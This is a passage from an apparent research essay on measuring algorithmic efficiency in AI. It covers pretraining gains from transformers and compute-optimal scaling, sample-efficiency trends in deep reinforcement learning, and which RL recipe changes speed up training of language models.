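This effect is modest, although Chen and colleagues present it as a break with conventional wisdom. The gain rises from 1.55 to 2.7 over five orders of magnitude of compute, or by about a quarter for each hundredfold increase. The gap between the Retro and modern transformers changes at a similar rate, which Gundlach and colleagues regard as negligible. By contrast, the gap between the LSTM and the transformer grows 3.6-fold over the same range.

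### Dividing compute between parameters and tokens

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between model size and training data, not in architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law according to which developers should use most of any extra compute for larger models and only a little for more text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. Later studies attributed the 2020 result to small test models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), and a fixed-length warm-up of the learning rate.

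Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the mistake instead of measuring it. They translated the older rule into

$$N = 3.6 \times 10^{-6}\, C^{0.73} \qquad T = 4.6 \times 10^{4}\, C^{0.27}$$

and put these values into the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with that study's own constants: $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

For a budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, the older rule prescribes about 50 billion parameters and only 43 billion tokens. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.094 + 0.433, or about 2.22, and most of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of text. The best split for the same budget is about 5.8 billion parameters and 373 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.12. With the best split, a developer could reach the same 2.22 loss on $3.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, 3.7 times less compute.

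At $10^{18}$ FLOP, the same calculation gives a gain of only 1.07, because the two rules recommend similar models at that budget. The scaling law is the same at every budget, but the older rule adds text too slowly as the budget grows, so the gain increases. The small gain at low budgets may help explain why the mistake lasted until 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that the error mattered little until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

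The calculation assumes that developers followed the older rule before 2022 and the newer one afterwards. For many models, only the developer knows how it chose the split, so 3.7 is the gain available from the correction, which may differ from the gain developers actually made.

### The breakdown at 2023 compute

Gundlach and colleagues combine these gains to get a total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360× at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The separate gains multiply to give the total, so their shares add up to 100% only on a logarithmic scale.

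| Change | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LSTM to transformer, with the older split | 352× | 5.86 | 72% |
| Correcting the split between parameters and tokens | 3.7× | 1.31 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 8.12 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in natural logs ((5.86 + 1.31)/8.12). The remaining factor of 2.6 is roughly the modern transformer's measured advantage of 1.33 over the Retro one, multiplied by the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues take from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. Other estimates of the mixture-of-experts gain are considerably higher. If the modern transformer's advantage over the Retro one were 2.7 instead of 1.33, the factor in the last row would double and the scale-dependent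 share would fall to about 81%.

The fitted curves reproduce the first two rows fairly well. The relevant budget here is the one that developers spent on transformers, so the gain has to be a function $g$ of the transformer's compute $C$, not of the LSTM's. Setting the losses of the LSTM and the Retro transformer equal gives

$$g(C) = \left(\frac{39.7}{74.9}\right)^{1/0.067} C^{\,0.089/0.067 - 1} \approx \frac{C^{0.328}}{13{,}000}$$

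At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP this comes to about 1,400, compared with 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300, in the table.

The function can also be used to calculate how much steady progress a single old invention can seem to produce. If the training budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows by a factor of $4.1^{0.328}$, or 1.59, every year, even if nobody invents anything. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the method of Ho and colleagues would count that growth as better algorithms.

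The yearly rate therefore depends on the reference algorithm. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts model every year, and the efficiency gain over an ordinary transformer is always a factor of 2. The developer's algorithms then improve exponentially relative to an LSTM, but do not improve after the first year relative to an ordinary transformer.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

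The transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. Gundlach and colleagues trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so by the rule of $6NT$ their largest transformer run took about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP and their largest LSTM run about $10^{17}$. The 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP is about 65,000 times that of the largest transformer run. Estimating a 1,300-fold advantage for a transformer at that budget requires predicting the loss of an LSTM trained with $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 170 million times the largest LSTM run. Even the 29-fold gap seems to depend on extrapolation, since by the fitted curve an LSTM needs about $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, more than the largest LSTM run used.

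Anson Ho, whose estimate the paper tried to explain, largely accepts the argument that the gains depend on scale. But writing for Epoch AI, he objects to "heroically extrapolating" across so many orders of magnitude, because the strength of that dependence could itself change with scale. He also notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains that depend on larger compute budgets explain this improvement poorly, and he thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

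An earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at 6,930, about twice the current figure, and the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, still gives the old number. Varying the exponents produces a range of 485 to 35,860 when the curves are held fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP. Without that constraint, the range widens to between 17 and 2.16 million, although such curves no longer match the losses measured in the experiments. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all of these cases, so the breakdown is more reliable than the total.

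Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Longer training sequences, however, might well have widened it. Every sequence was 128 tokens long, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that transformers scale better than LSTMs because they make use of long contexts.

The account largely leaves out data and tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Changing the tokeniser, like changing the corpus, makes losses hard to compare. Gundlach and colleagues found estimated gains of up to 3 times for data and 1.68 times for tokenisers, but thought them too uncertain to include. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubts the tokeniser figure in particular, on the grounds that it comes from comparing good practice with an English-only tokeniser applied to multilingual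 text. Data is probably the larger omission, given the 12-fold gain in Patel and Han's experiments.

These missing items would have to contribute a factor of 6.5 to raise 3,360 to 22,000, but only a factor of 2.2 to raise it to about 7,400, the total implied by Ho and colleagues' preferred doubling time. Because the breakdown and the overall estimate are both so uncertain, being able to reconcile them is weak evidence that the breakdown is right.

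### What is left for reinforcement learning

Developers used transformers for RL both last year and this year, so both years' results already include any benefit from the architecture. Even if transformers made RL updates 77 times as efficient as they would be on an LSTM, that would be a one-time gain from the change of architecture, and it could not make next year's RL more efficient than this year's.

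The transformer's lead over LSTMs grows with compute, so a yearly rate of progress measured against LSTMs includes some of the benefit of training at larger scale. A forecast extrapolated from a transformer scaling curve already includes that benefit, so multiplying that forecast by the yearly rate counts the benefit twice. Carrying the same rate over to RL repeats the mistake.

Correcting the split between parameters and tokens was also a one-time gain. As with Chinchilla, it probably reduced the compute per rollout, because the better split in the example above gives a model nearly nine times smaller. Developers who already train small models on large amounts of text can't get that reduction again.

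Direct transfer therefore has to come mainly from the last row of the breakdown. A 2.6-fold gain from 2017 to 2023 is a factor of 1.17 a year, or 1.32 if the Retro comparison on individual runs is right. Patel and Han's rate for model recipes, 1.24, is between these. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which relies partly on the same paper, guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm have brought less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. If that full 30% carried over to RL, the overall gain in the earlier example of evenly split compute would be about 1.8, compared with 1.5 with no transfer and 3 with full transfer.

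These rates may miss improvements that matter more in RL than in pretraining. Patel and Han think many recipe changes were valuable mainly because they made larger and longer runs possible, for example by preventing gradients from exploding. Other changes reduced the compute needed for long contexts, a benefit that experiments on 128-token sequences could hardly detect. RL rollouts are often far longer than that, so these changes might save a larger share of the compute in RL.

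New scale-dependent changes could also bring gains, but how those gains might reach RL depends on the kind of change. Model growth is a pretraining schedule, and the network has reached its final depth by the time RL starts, so any benefit has to come through a better base model. Each rollout also runs through the network at its deepest, which takes more compute per token than the average pretraining step did. Chen and colleagues also tested a smaller change, an operator that normalises the signal between blocks and adds back the output of an earlier block. It reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 at $10^{20}$ FLOP. The operator remains part of the network, so it could in principle affect the RL updates as well, though their experiments cover only pretraining.

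The value of RL may also depend on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, builds on an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues and calls it "rather likely" that RLVR and other important post-training techniques become much more valuable with scale. RLVR barely works on a model that almost never succeeds at the task. Several studies also report that small models' performance under RLVR levels off far below what larger models reach with longer training.

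If that is right, better pretraining algorithms might help RL in the same way a larger pretraining budget does, by improving the base model. This also assumes that RL responds the same way whether the base model was improved by better algorithms or by more compute. The small-model evidence doesn't test that assumption, because those models differ in size and training length rather than in their pretraining algorithms.

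According to Forethought, nobody has measured a compute-equivalent gain for RLVR as a function of training compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pretraining. Such an experiment would be hard to design because RLVR comes after pretraining and further rounds of data selection and training, each of which adds choices that could affect the result. It is also unclear what to measure. Much of RL's value probably lies in improving performance on tasks unlike those used in training, and Forethought knows of no publicly proposed way to measure that kind of generalisation clearly. Scores on familiar maths problems would be easy to collect but could misrepresent how the benefit grows with scale.

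## Sample efficiency in agents that learn games and control from scratch

Efficiency has been measured for longer in an older kind of RL than in RLVR. In this older kind, a network starts with random parameters and learns to play a video game or move a simulated robot entirely by trial and error. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines an algorithm's sample efficiency on a task as $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of samples it needs to reach a chosen score. A sample is one frame of the game or one step of the simulation.

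Dorner took data from training curves in published papers, which show how an agent's score rose as it gathered experience, and did not rerun any algorithms. Dorner recorded how many samples each agent had used when it first reached the chosen score, then fitted an exponential to the lowest number any agent had needed by each date. The fit also included papers that brought no improvement, using the lowest number so far as their value, so periods without progress lengthened the doubling time.

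| Tasks | What the agent observes | Doubling time of sample efficiency | Gain per year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 57 Atari games | Pixels | 10–18 months | 1.6–2.3× |
| Simulated control | State of the simulator | 5–24 months | 1.4–5.3× |
| Simulated control | Pixels | 4–9 months | 2.5–8× |

The ranges reflect different tasks and different target scores. On Atari, the doubling time was 11 months for the score of DQN, an influential agent from 2015, and 18 months for that of C51, a stronger agent from 2017. The C51 figure is less reliable because the record for reaching that score changed only once in three years. The fast rates for control from pixels are based on an even shorter period, since the benchmark dates from 2018. Dorner points out that if one of those trends continued, an agent would learn to make a simulated walker walk from a single sample within six and a half years.

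### Fewer samples can mean more compute

These doubling times can't be compared directly with Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a fixed pretraining loss halves every 8.4 months, because an agent can use more compute to learn from fewer samples. Most of the agents in Dorner's data keep their past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. The replay ratio is the number of updates per step in the environment. DQN makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. An agent with a higher ratio learns more from each step but uses more compute per step.

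Rainbow, a successor to DQN, needed less than a tenth as many samples after researchers retuned it for small amounts of data, mainly by making it update more often. One retuned version used 32 times as much compute per sample. If both figures apply to the same run, total compute roughly tripled, which a pretraining researcher would count as a loss of efficiency.

Where simulations were easy to run, researchers used far more samples rather than fewer. Between 2015 and 2020, the largest Atari experiments grew from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, or from 38.6 days of play to 47.6 years. (Dorner's text says "38.6 hours", but *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) gives 38.5 days for the same number of frames.) The best median score doubled every 12 months when the number of frames was unlimited, and every 23 months when it stayed at 200 million. Dorner attributes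 about half of the progress in scores to the use of more samples.

Another difference is that a language model starts RL after training on a large part of the internet. An agent that learns Atari from pixels has to learn what a ball or a ladder looks like before it can learn how to respond to one, and its sample count includes both. Much of Dorner's trend could therefore come from faster learning of things that a language model learns in pretraining.

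### Where the gains came from

Most of these agents learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards a target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward it just received, $s'$ is the state it reached, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The target contains the network's own estimate for the next state. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets the agent learn from a single step without waiting for the end of the game.

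According to Dorner, off-policy algorithms, which can learn from experience collected by earlier versions of the agent, set almost all the records. Better exploration helped, as did adding a second value network to keep value estimates from drifting upwards. World models, which are learned simulators of the environment in which the agent can practise, helped in control. These ideas are specific to RL. The clearest example of an idea borrowed from outside RL was the auxiliary objective, an extra task such as compressing and reconstructing each frame, which teaches the network useful features before rewards can. Architecture seems to have contributed little in this period, since the versions of DQN that dominate the Atari comparison all had networks of the same size.

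*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) started from Agent57, the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, and cut the frames needed to do so from 78 billion to 390 million. This 200-fold saving depends on the slowest game, since the agent has to beat the benchmark on every one. The median saving per game was 35-fold.

Most of their changes concern how the agent learns values. Earlier agents computed the target $y$ with a target network, a delayed copy of the value network. The delay stabilises learning but slows the spread of new information. Kapturowski and colleagues used the current network instead, and ignored any update that would push an estimate further from the delayed copy's estimate once the two were already far apart. Of all the changes they tested, undoing this one hurt performance the most. They took the body of the network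 from supervised learning, using an image recognition design that works without normalisation layers. They chose it after finding that several common normalisation layers made their agent worse.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) tested an agent called BBF on a benchmark that allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games, or just under two hours of play per game. BBF reached human-level performance with a fifth of the samples that its predecessor, SR-SPR, needed and at most a sixteenth of what DQN or Rainbow needed. On a wider set of 55 games, BBF after two hours of play roughly matched DQN after 130 to 500 times as much, depending on the comparison in the paper.

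BBF replaced DQN's small image network with a 15-layer residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input, and made every layer four times as wide. It also used AdamW's weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each update, and a self-supervised loss adapted from work on images. Its other changes apply only to RL: eight updates per step, periodic resets of the network, and a target that spans ten steps at first and three later.

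The fivefold gain can't be divided neatly between the two groups, because the large network was useful only in combination with the other changes. When Schwarzer and colleagues widened the network of SR-SPR, its performance peaked at one to two times the original width and then collapsed, whereas BBF kept improving. The gain did not come from extra compute, since a BBF run took about 5 GPU-hours, compared with about 6 for SR-SPR at its highest replay ratio.

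### What happened to borrowed architectures

The transformer, which gave pretraining its largest single gain, at first did very badly in this kind of RL. In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019) trained agents for 10 billion steps on DMLab-30, a set of thirty 3D tasks. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100, an agent with LSTM memory reached 99.3 and one with a standard transformer reached 5.0.

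Moving the normalisation from after each block's computation to before it, and adding an activation function, raised the transformer's score to 107.0. Gundlach and colleagues tested nearly the same change in pretraining and found that it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. So a change that only made pretraining more efficient determined whether the RL agent learned at all. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that the new order lets the current observation pass through the untrained network almost unaltered, so the agent can learn to react to it before learning to use memory.

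The rearranged transformer was still unstable to train. On a maze task with 25 settings, its training diverged in 16% of runs, while the LSTM's never did. Parisotto and colleagues then replaced each block's simple addition with a learned gate that starts out mostly closed. This version never diverged on the maze and scored 117.6 on DMLab-30. It had seven times as many parameters as the LSTM, but a smaller version with 2.4 times as many still scored 111.5. *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes another remedy, which is to choose the starting parameters carefully so that layer normalisation is unnecessary.

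Enlarging an agent's networks could also hurt its performance. In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this with soft actor-critic (SAC), a continuous-control algorithm in which an actor network chooses actions and critic networks estimate their value. As plain networks grew from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters, performance on three humanoid tasks fell, but with the SimBa architecture it rose. SimBa rescales each observation using a running mean and variance, passes it through residual blocks much like the feed-forward part of a transformer, and normalises the result.

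On the hardest humanoid and dog tasks, where the maximum return is 1,000, switching to the SimBa architecture added 570 points to SAC and 170 to TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a world model. Lee and colleagues kept TD-MPC2's parameter count the same, so its gain came from the structure alone. They attribute the results to a bias towards simple functions, and architectures that scored higher on their measure of simplicity did scale better. But they compared only a handful of architectures, and SimBa's components also stabilise the critic, which could explain the pattern equally well.

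Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, reached a similar result after training more than 15,000 agents. Their algorithm, BRO, uses a critic of about 5 million parameters, about seven times the usual size, with layer normalisation, weight decay and resets. On the dog and humanoid tasks, TD-MPC2 needed about 2.5 times as many steps to match BRO. Enlarging the critic was a better use of compute than updating it more often. A critic of 26 million parameters with one update per step clearly beat a small critic with fifteen updates per step, and took a third of the time.

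Some RL-specific techniques, such as optimistic exploration, helped BRO when its critic had 1 or 5 million parameters but not when it had 26 million. Scale can apparently replace some hand-designed RL techniques, but not all of them, since the same architecture performed poorly inside ordinary SAC. Both teams also found that only enlarging the critic helped, while enlarging the actor did little and sometimes made the agent worse.

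In *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024) borrowed the mixture-of-experts layer from language models, replacing one layer of Rainbow's network with several parallel copies, called experts. Going from one expert to eight improved performance on 20 Atari games by 20%, while making the ordinary layer eight times as wide reduced it by about 40%. The improvement remained when they shrank the experts until the total size matched the original layer, so it came more from the structure than from added capacity. It also depended on "soft" routing, in which every expert receives a weighted blend of the whole input. Routing each piece of input to a single expert, which is closer to the practice in language models, brought no further gain as the number of experts grew.

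The choice of loss function can affect performance as much as the choice of layer. *Stop Regressing* (2024) repeats the mixture-of-experts experiment but trains the value network with cross-entropy, the kind of loss used in pretraining, instead of squared error. This change improved performance by about the same factor regardless of the number of experts.

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025) trained simulated robots to reach commanded goals without rewards or demonstrations. They used a contrastive objective, which teaches a network to tell matching pairs of inputs from mismatched ones. Their networks had up to 1,024 layers, while most RL networks had two to five, and the added depth improved performance by 2 to 50 times, depending on the task. These figures measure gains in performance rather than savings in samples, so they can't be compared with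 Dorner's. They do suggest that the training objective was a major reason earlier work was limited to small networks.

All of these gains come partly from catching up. RL researchers were still training small, plain networks years after image and language researchers had started using residual connections and normalisation. Current language models already have these components, so adding them can't improve RLVR again, and the same is true of the switch to transformers.

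### Why larger networks failed

Bootstrapping is the most obvious culprit. Suppose a state offers ten actions that are all worth exactly zero, and the network's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the ten estimates will be about 1.54 on average, and the target $y$ takes the largest. If the same thing happens in every state, the average overestimate $u$ settles where

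$$u = \gamma\,(u + 1.54)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 152, so random errors of size 1 have become a systematic error more than a hundred times larger. Real agents don't behave this regularly, but the feedback does occur, and a large network can make it worse by closely fitting its own mistakes.

Nauman and colleagues measured the damage on the dog tasks by running the same algorithm with three architectures. The prediction error in the table is the gap between the critic's estimate and its target.

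| Architecture | Final return | Average estimated value | Prediction error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BRO's own | 763.5 | 58 | 0.38 |
| Residual, with spectral normalisation | 73.5 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Plain | 167 | 120,000 | 60,300,000 |

Rewards in these tasks are at most 1 per step, so with a discount of 0.99 no true value can exceed 100. The plain network's estimates were more than a thousand times too high. But overestimation is only part of the problem. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, kept the estimates in a plausible range, yet that agent scored even lower because its critic could not fit its targets.

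Another part is that a value network's target, unlike the next token in a fixed text, changes whenever the network does, and the states it must evaluate change as the agent improves. A target network slows the change in targets. Schwarzer and colleagues found that it became critical once they enlarged the network, although earlier agents on the same benchmark had often done without one.

The third mechanism is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data after long training on old data. Schwarzer and colleagues build on a 2022 finding by Nikishin and colleagues that deep RL networks overfit to their early experience. To counter this, every 40,000 updates BBF gives its final layers fresh random parameters and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random values. The agent then uses the replay buffer to relearn what it lost. In the mixture-of-experts experiments,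 Obando-Ceron and colleagues found fewer dormant neurons (units that hardly ever respond) and more varied internal features than in the ordinary network. These are signs of better-preserved plasticity, though they don't prove that it caused the higher scores.

A better architecture seems to reduce the need for resets. Lee and colleagues raised their agent's replay ratio from 2 to 16 without resets, and performance improved with each increase, though adding resets still helped.

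### Which of these problems RLVR shares

RLVR with GRPO has no bootstrapped values. Its reward and baseline both come from graded answers, so the model's own errors can't inflate them. PPO can bring back some of this error feedback where it uses the value function's estimates in place of later rewards. GRPO also has no critic to enlarge, and the gains from scale in BRO and SimBa came from enlarging the critic. Those results are therefore little evidence of how the size of a language model, which is the actor, affects its RL.

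The training data change as the model learns, both in agents trained from scratch and in pretrained language models trained with reinforcement learning, and this may also cause problems for Adam's momentum. For the language model, the weight of a correct answer changes too, falling from 0.75 to 0.25 as its success rate on the problem rises from a quarter to three quarters. But the reward for a given answer stays fixed, and a base model that can already write a sensible attempt needs to change less than an Atari agent that starts by pressing buttons at random. The early instability that Parisotto and colleagues had to fix should also matter less in a pretrained transformer.

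It is less clear whether RLVR causes loss of plasticity. A language model starts RL after very long training on a different objective, which might leave it less able to adapt. But RLVR usually generates fresh rollouts and uses each for only one or a few updates, so it is much less likely than BBF to overfit to old data. BBF makes eight updates per step on batches of 32, so it trains on each step of experience about 256 times on average. None of these experiments involved a pretrained language model. If long RLVR runs do cause loss of plasticity, developers will need a less drastic remedy than BBF's, because resetting the network would erase the pretraining.

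## Which changes make RL on language models more efficient

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) directly tested which changes help a pretrained language model learn from RL, a question that experiments on game-playing agents can't settle. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter language model on maths problems while varying one part of the RL recipe at a time. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used the same number, on older chips, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL, equal to 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute.

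The starting model, its architecture and the optimiser (AdamW) stayed the same within each comparison of recipes, so any improvement came from the RL recipe and not from gains in pretraining.

### Speed and ceiling

Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 problems from their training set. Every 100 updates, the model attempted each of these problems 16 times, and the share of right answers gave the pass rate $R$. A pass rate can't exceed 1, so they fitted it with an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, instead of the power law that researchers use for pretraining loss:

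$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the compute in GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run approaches as compute grows without limit. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its possible gain.

$B$ sets how steep the curve is. Reaching 80% of the possible gain takes $16^{1/B}$ times as much compute as reaching 20%. For the recipe that Khatri and colleagues settled on, $B$ was 1.92, which gives a factor of 4.2. In a run that mixed maths and code, $B$ was only 1.09 on the coding problems, so the factor was 12.7.

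The final recipe had a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 2,542 GPU-hours, so after 5,084 GPU-hours it had made 79% of its possible gain. If a new technique halved $C_{\text{mid}}$, the run would get that far in 2,542 GPU-hours. It would also need half the compute to reach any other point on the curve, because $C$ appears in the formula only as $C_{\text{mid}}/C$. Halving $C_{\text{mid}}$ is therefore a compute-equivalent gain of exactly 2.

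Raising the ceiling has no fixed multiplier. Solving the formula for the compute needed to reach a pass rate $R$ gives

$$C = C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{R - R_0}{A - R}\right)^{1/B}$$

If two recipes differ only in their ceilings, 0.52 and 0.61, the one with the lower ceiling needs $\left(\frac{0.61 - R}{0.52 - R}\right)^{1/B}$ times as much compute to reach a target $R$. This ratio depends heavily on $R$.

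| Target pass rate | Gain from raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
|---:|---:|
| 0.40 | 1.3× |
| 0.50 | 2.4× |
| 0.51 | 3.3× |
| 0.519 | 10× |
| 0.55 | None defined: the lower recipe never gets there |

The gain would look minor if measured at 0.40, but the change would be indispensable to someone who needed to reach 0.55. A change in $B$ also has no fixed multiplier, because a steeper curve with the same $C_{\text{mid}}$ is lower before the midpoint and higher after it.

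A higher ceiling can also come with slower progress. When Khatri and colleagues raised the batch size from 768 to 2,048 rollouts, the ceiling rose from 0.61 to 0.645, but $C_{\text{mid}}$ more than quadrupled, to 10,909 GPU-hours. For any starting pass rate below 0.5, the two fitted curves cross only after more than 20,000 GPU-hours, so a developer who compared the batch sizes over a shorter run would pick the one with the lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues advise choosing the recipe with the higher ceiling first, then improving its speed.

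### What each change did

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" tested changes to a baseline that resembled GRPO. The researchers first changed one thing at a time, usually in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Finally, they undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

The first choice was how to schedule the work. In their setup, 64 GPUs generate rollouts and 16 compute the updates. Under the common schedule, the generators produce a large batch and the trainers make eight updates from it, so the last update uses rollouts from a model that is seven updates old. Under the alternative, PipelineRL, the generators never stop and switch to the new parameters as soon as an update is ready, even in the middle of an answer.

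PipelineRL was much faster, which Khatri and colleagues attribute to less idle GPU time and to rollouts that come from a more recent model. The first reduces the GPU time per rollout and the second could reduce the number of rollouts needed, but a measurement in GPU-hours can't separate the two effects. They describe the ceilings of the two schedules as similar in the main text, but in an appendix they list PipelineRL among the few changes that move the ceiling.

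The next choice was the loss function. A rollout can come from an older model than the one being updated, so the loss weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability when the rollout was generated. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, clips this ratio, so a token in a correct answer stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes about 1.26. For example, a token whose probability has risen from 1% to 2% has a ratio of 2, so it contributes nothing under DAPO. CISPO, a loss from the Chinese company MiniMax, only caps the weight, at 4 or more in these experiments, so the same token would still count, with a weight of 2. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer.

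CISPO and GSPO both reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO. DAPO's ceiling depended on where the clipping started, whereas caps of 4, 5 and 8 made no real difference to CISPO. One possible reason is that clipping mostly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1% only has to rise to 1.26% before DAPO drops it, but a token at 90% can never reach the limit. If a better line of reasoning begins with a word the model rarely chooses, DAPO will reinforce it slowly. GSPO did nearly as well as CISPO, but several of its runs collapsed partway through, so Khatri and colleagues chose CISPO.

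The largest gain in the study came from computing the model's output layer, which produces the token probabilities, with 32-bit numbers in both the generators and the trainers. This raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Generators and trainers run the same model on different software, and rounding gives them slightly different probabilities for the same token. The probability ratio in the loss is then wrong even when the parameters are identical. The mismatch is worst at the output layer.

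Khatri and colleagues also tested changes to which rollouts count and by how much. GRPO averages the loss within each rollout first, so every rollout has equal weight regardless of length. Giving each prompt equal weight instead raised the ceiling. Advantage normalisation divides $R - b$ in the policy gradient by a standard deviation. Computing that deviation over a prompt's own rollouts, computing it over the whole batch, and skipping the normalisation all gave similar results. Leaving out groups whose rollouts all got the same reward also raised the ceiling, as did permanently dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

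| Change to the baseline | Result in the first round |
|---|---|
| CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO | Much higher ceiling |
| 32-bit output layer | Ceiling up from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Equal weight for each prompt | Higher ceiling |
| Leaving out groups with identical rewards | Higher ceiling |
| Dropping problems the model has mastered | Higher ceiling |
| PipelineRL | Much faster, similar ceiling |
| Different advantage normalisation | Little change in either |

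In the second round, by contrast, undoing any one choice, including the 32-bit output layer or the CISPO loss, left the ceiling within 0.02 of ScaleRL's, the margin of error Khatri and colleagues estimated from three identical runs. These changes mainly affected speed. Going back to DAPO, for example, lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. If $C_{\text{mid}}$ stayed the same, the DAPO version would need about 16% more compute than ScaleRL to make 90% of its possible gain.

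The two rounds are compatible if several changes solve the same problem. The 32-bit layer reduces errors in the ratio, and CISPO is less sensitive to the ratio, so either one seems to be enough on this model. But the 32-bit layer still helped ScaleRL on a larger mixture-of-experts model. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap between the parts of a transformer in pretraining.

The first round may also have exaggerated the differences in ceiling. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours because too many answers ran past the length limit, and its low ceiling may partly reflect that breakdown. On ScaleRL's curve, a run of 4,000 GPU-hours covers about 70% of the possible gain and a run of 16,000 covers 97%, so the second round's ceilings required much less extrapolation. In their summary, Khatri and colleagues say that loss averaging, normalisation, problem selection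 and the asynchronous schedule mainly affect speed, which agrees better with the second round than with the first.

The changes that clearly raised the ceiling of the finished recipe were bigger batches, longer answers and a larger model. Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 lifted the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, but it also made $C_{\text{mid}}$ more than four times as high. These changes are ways to use more compute productively rather than ways to need less of it.

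Two smaller studies also find that the choice of RL algorithm affects speed more reliably than final performance. *TIER* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO, GRPO with batch-normalised advantages, and DAPO on an 8-billion-parameter model that learns to combine software tools. All three reached a high reward by the end. GRPO's reward stayed between 0.72 and 0.75 from step 100 to 350, then climbed to nearly 0.9 after step 400. A sigmoid fitted to the first 350 steps would have put GRPO's ceiling far too low.

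*SignalReasoner* (2026) reports that GSPO and a related method, GMPO, converged much faster than GRPO when a 3-billion-parameter model was trained with RL on the mathematics of signals. The gap narrowed when the model first learned from worked solutions. Khatri and colleagues also trained their model on worked solutions before RL, using about 32 billion tokens, so their comparisons might have come out differently on a base model.

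### A source of progress with no measured rate

Most of these changes have no counterpart in pretraining, with batch size and the choice of training examples as the main exceptions. Pretraining has no generators to keep busy, no stale rollouts to correct for and no ratio to clip. Numerical precision matters in pretraining too, but the error that the 32-bit layer removes arises only when two programs must compute the same probability for a token.

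RL on language models could therefore become more efficient every year through changes specific to RL, even if nothing carried over from pretraining. The rate of efficiency gains in pretraining, whether 1.6 or 3 times a year, doesn't indicate how fast RL would improve.

There seems to be no public estimate of how much RL efficiency improves each year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* comes closest to an estimate for 2026. It describes the data on RL scaling as thin and gives no rate, but suggests, as an informed judgement, that there has "likely been substantial compute efficiency progress in RL" since OpenAI's o1 and o3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* bases the rate of efficiency progress in its model on data series for pretraining, image classification and the price of inference.

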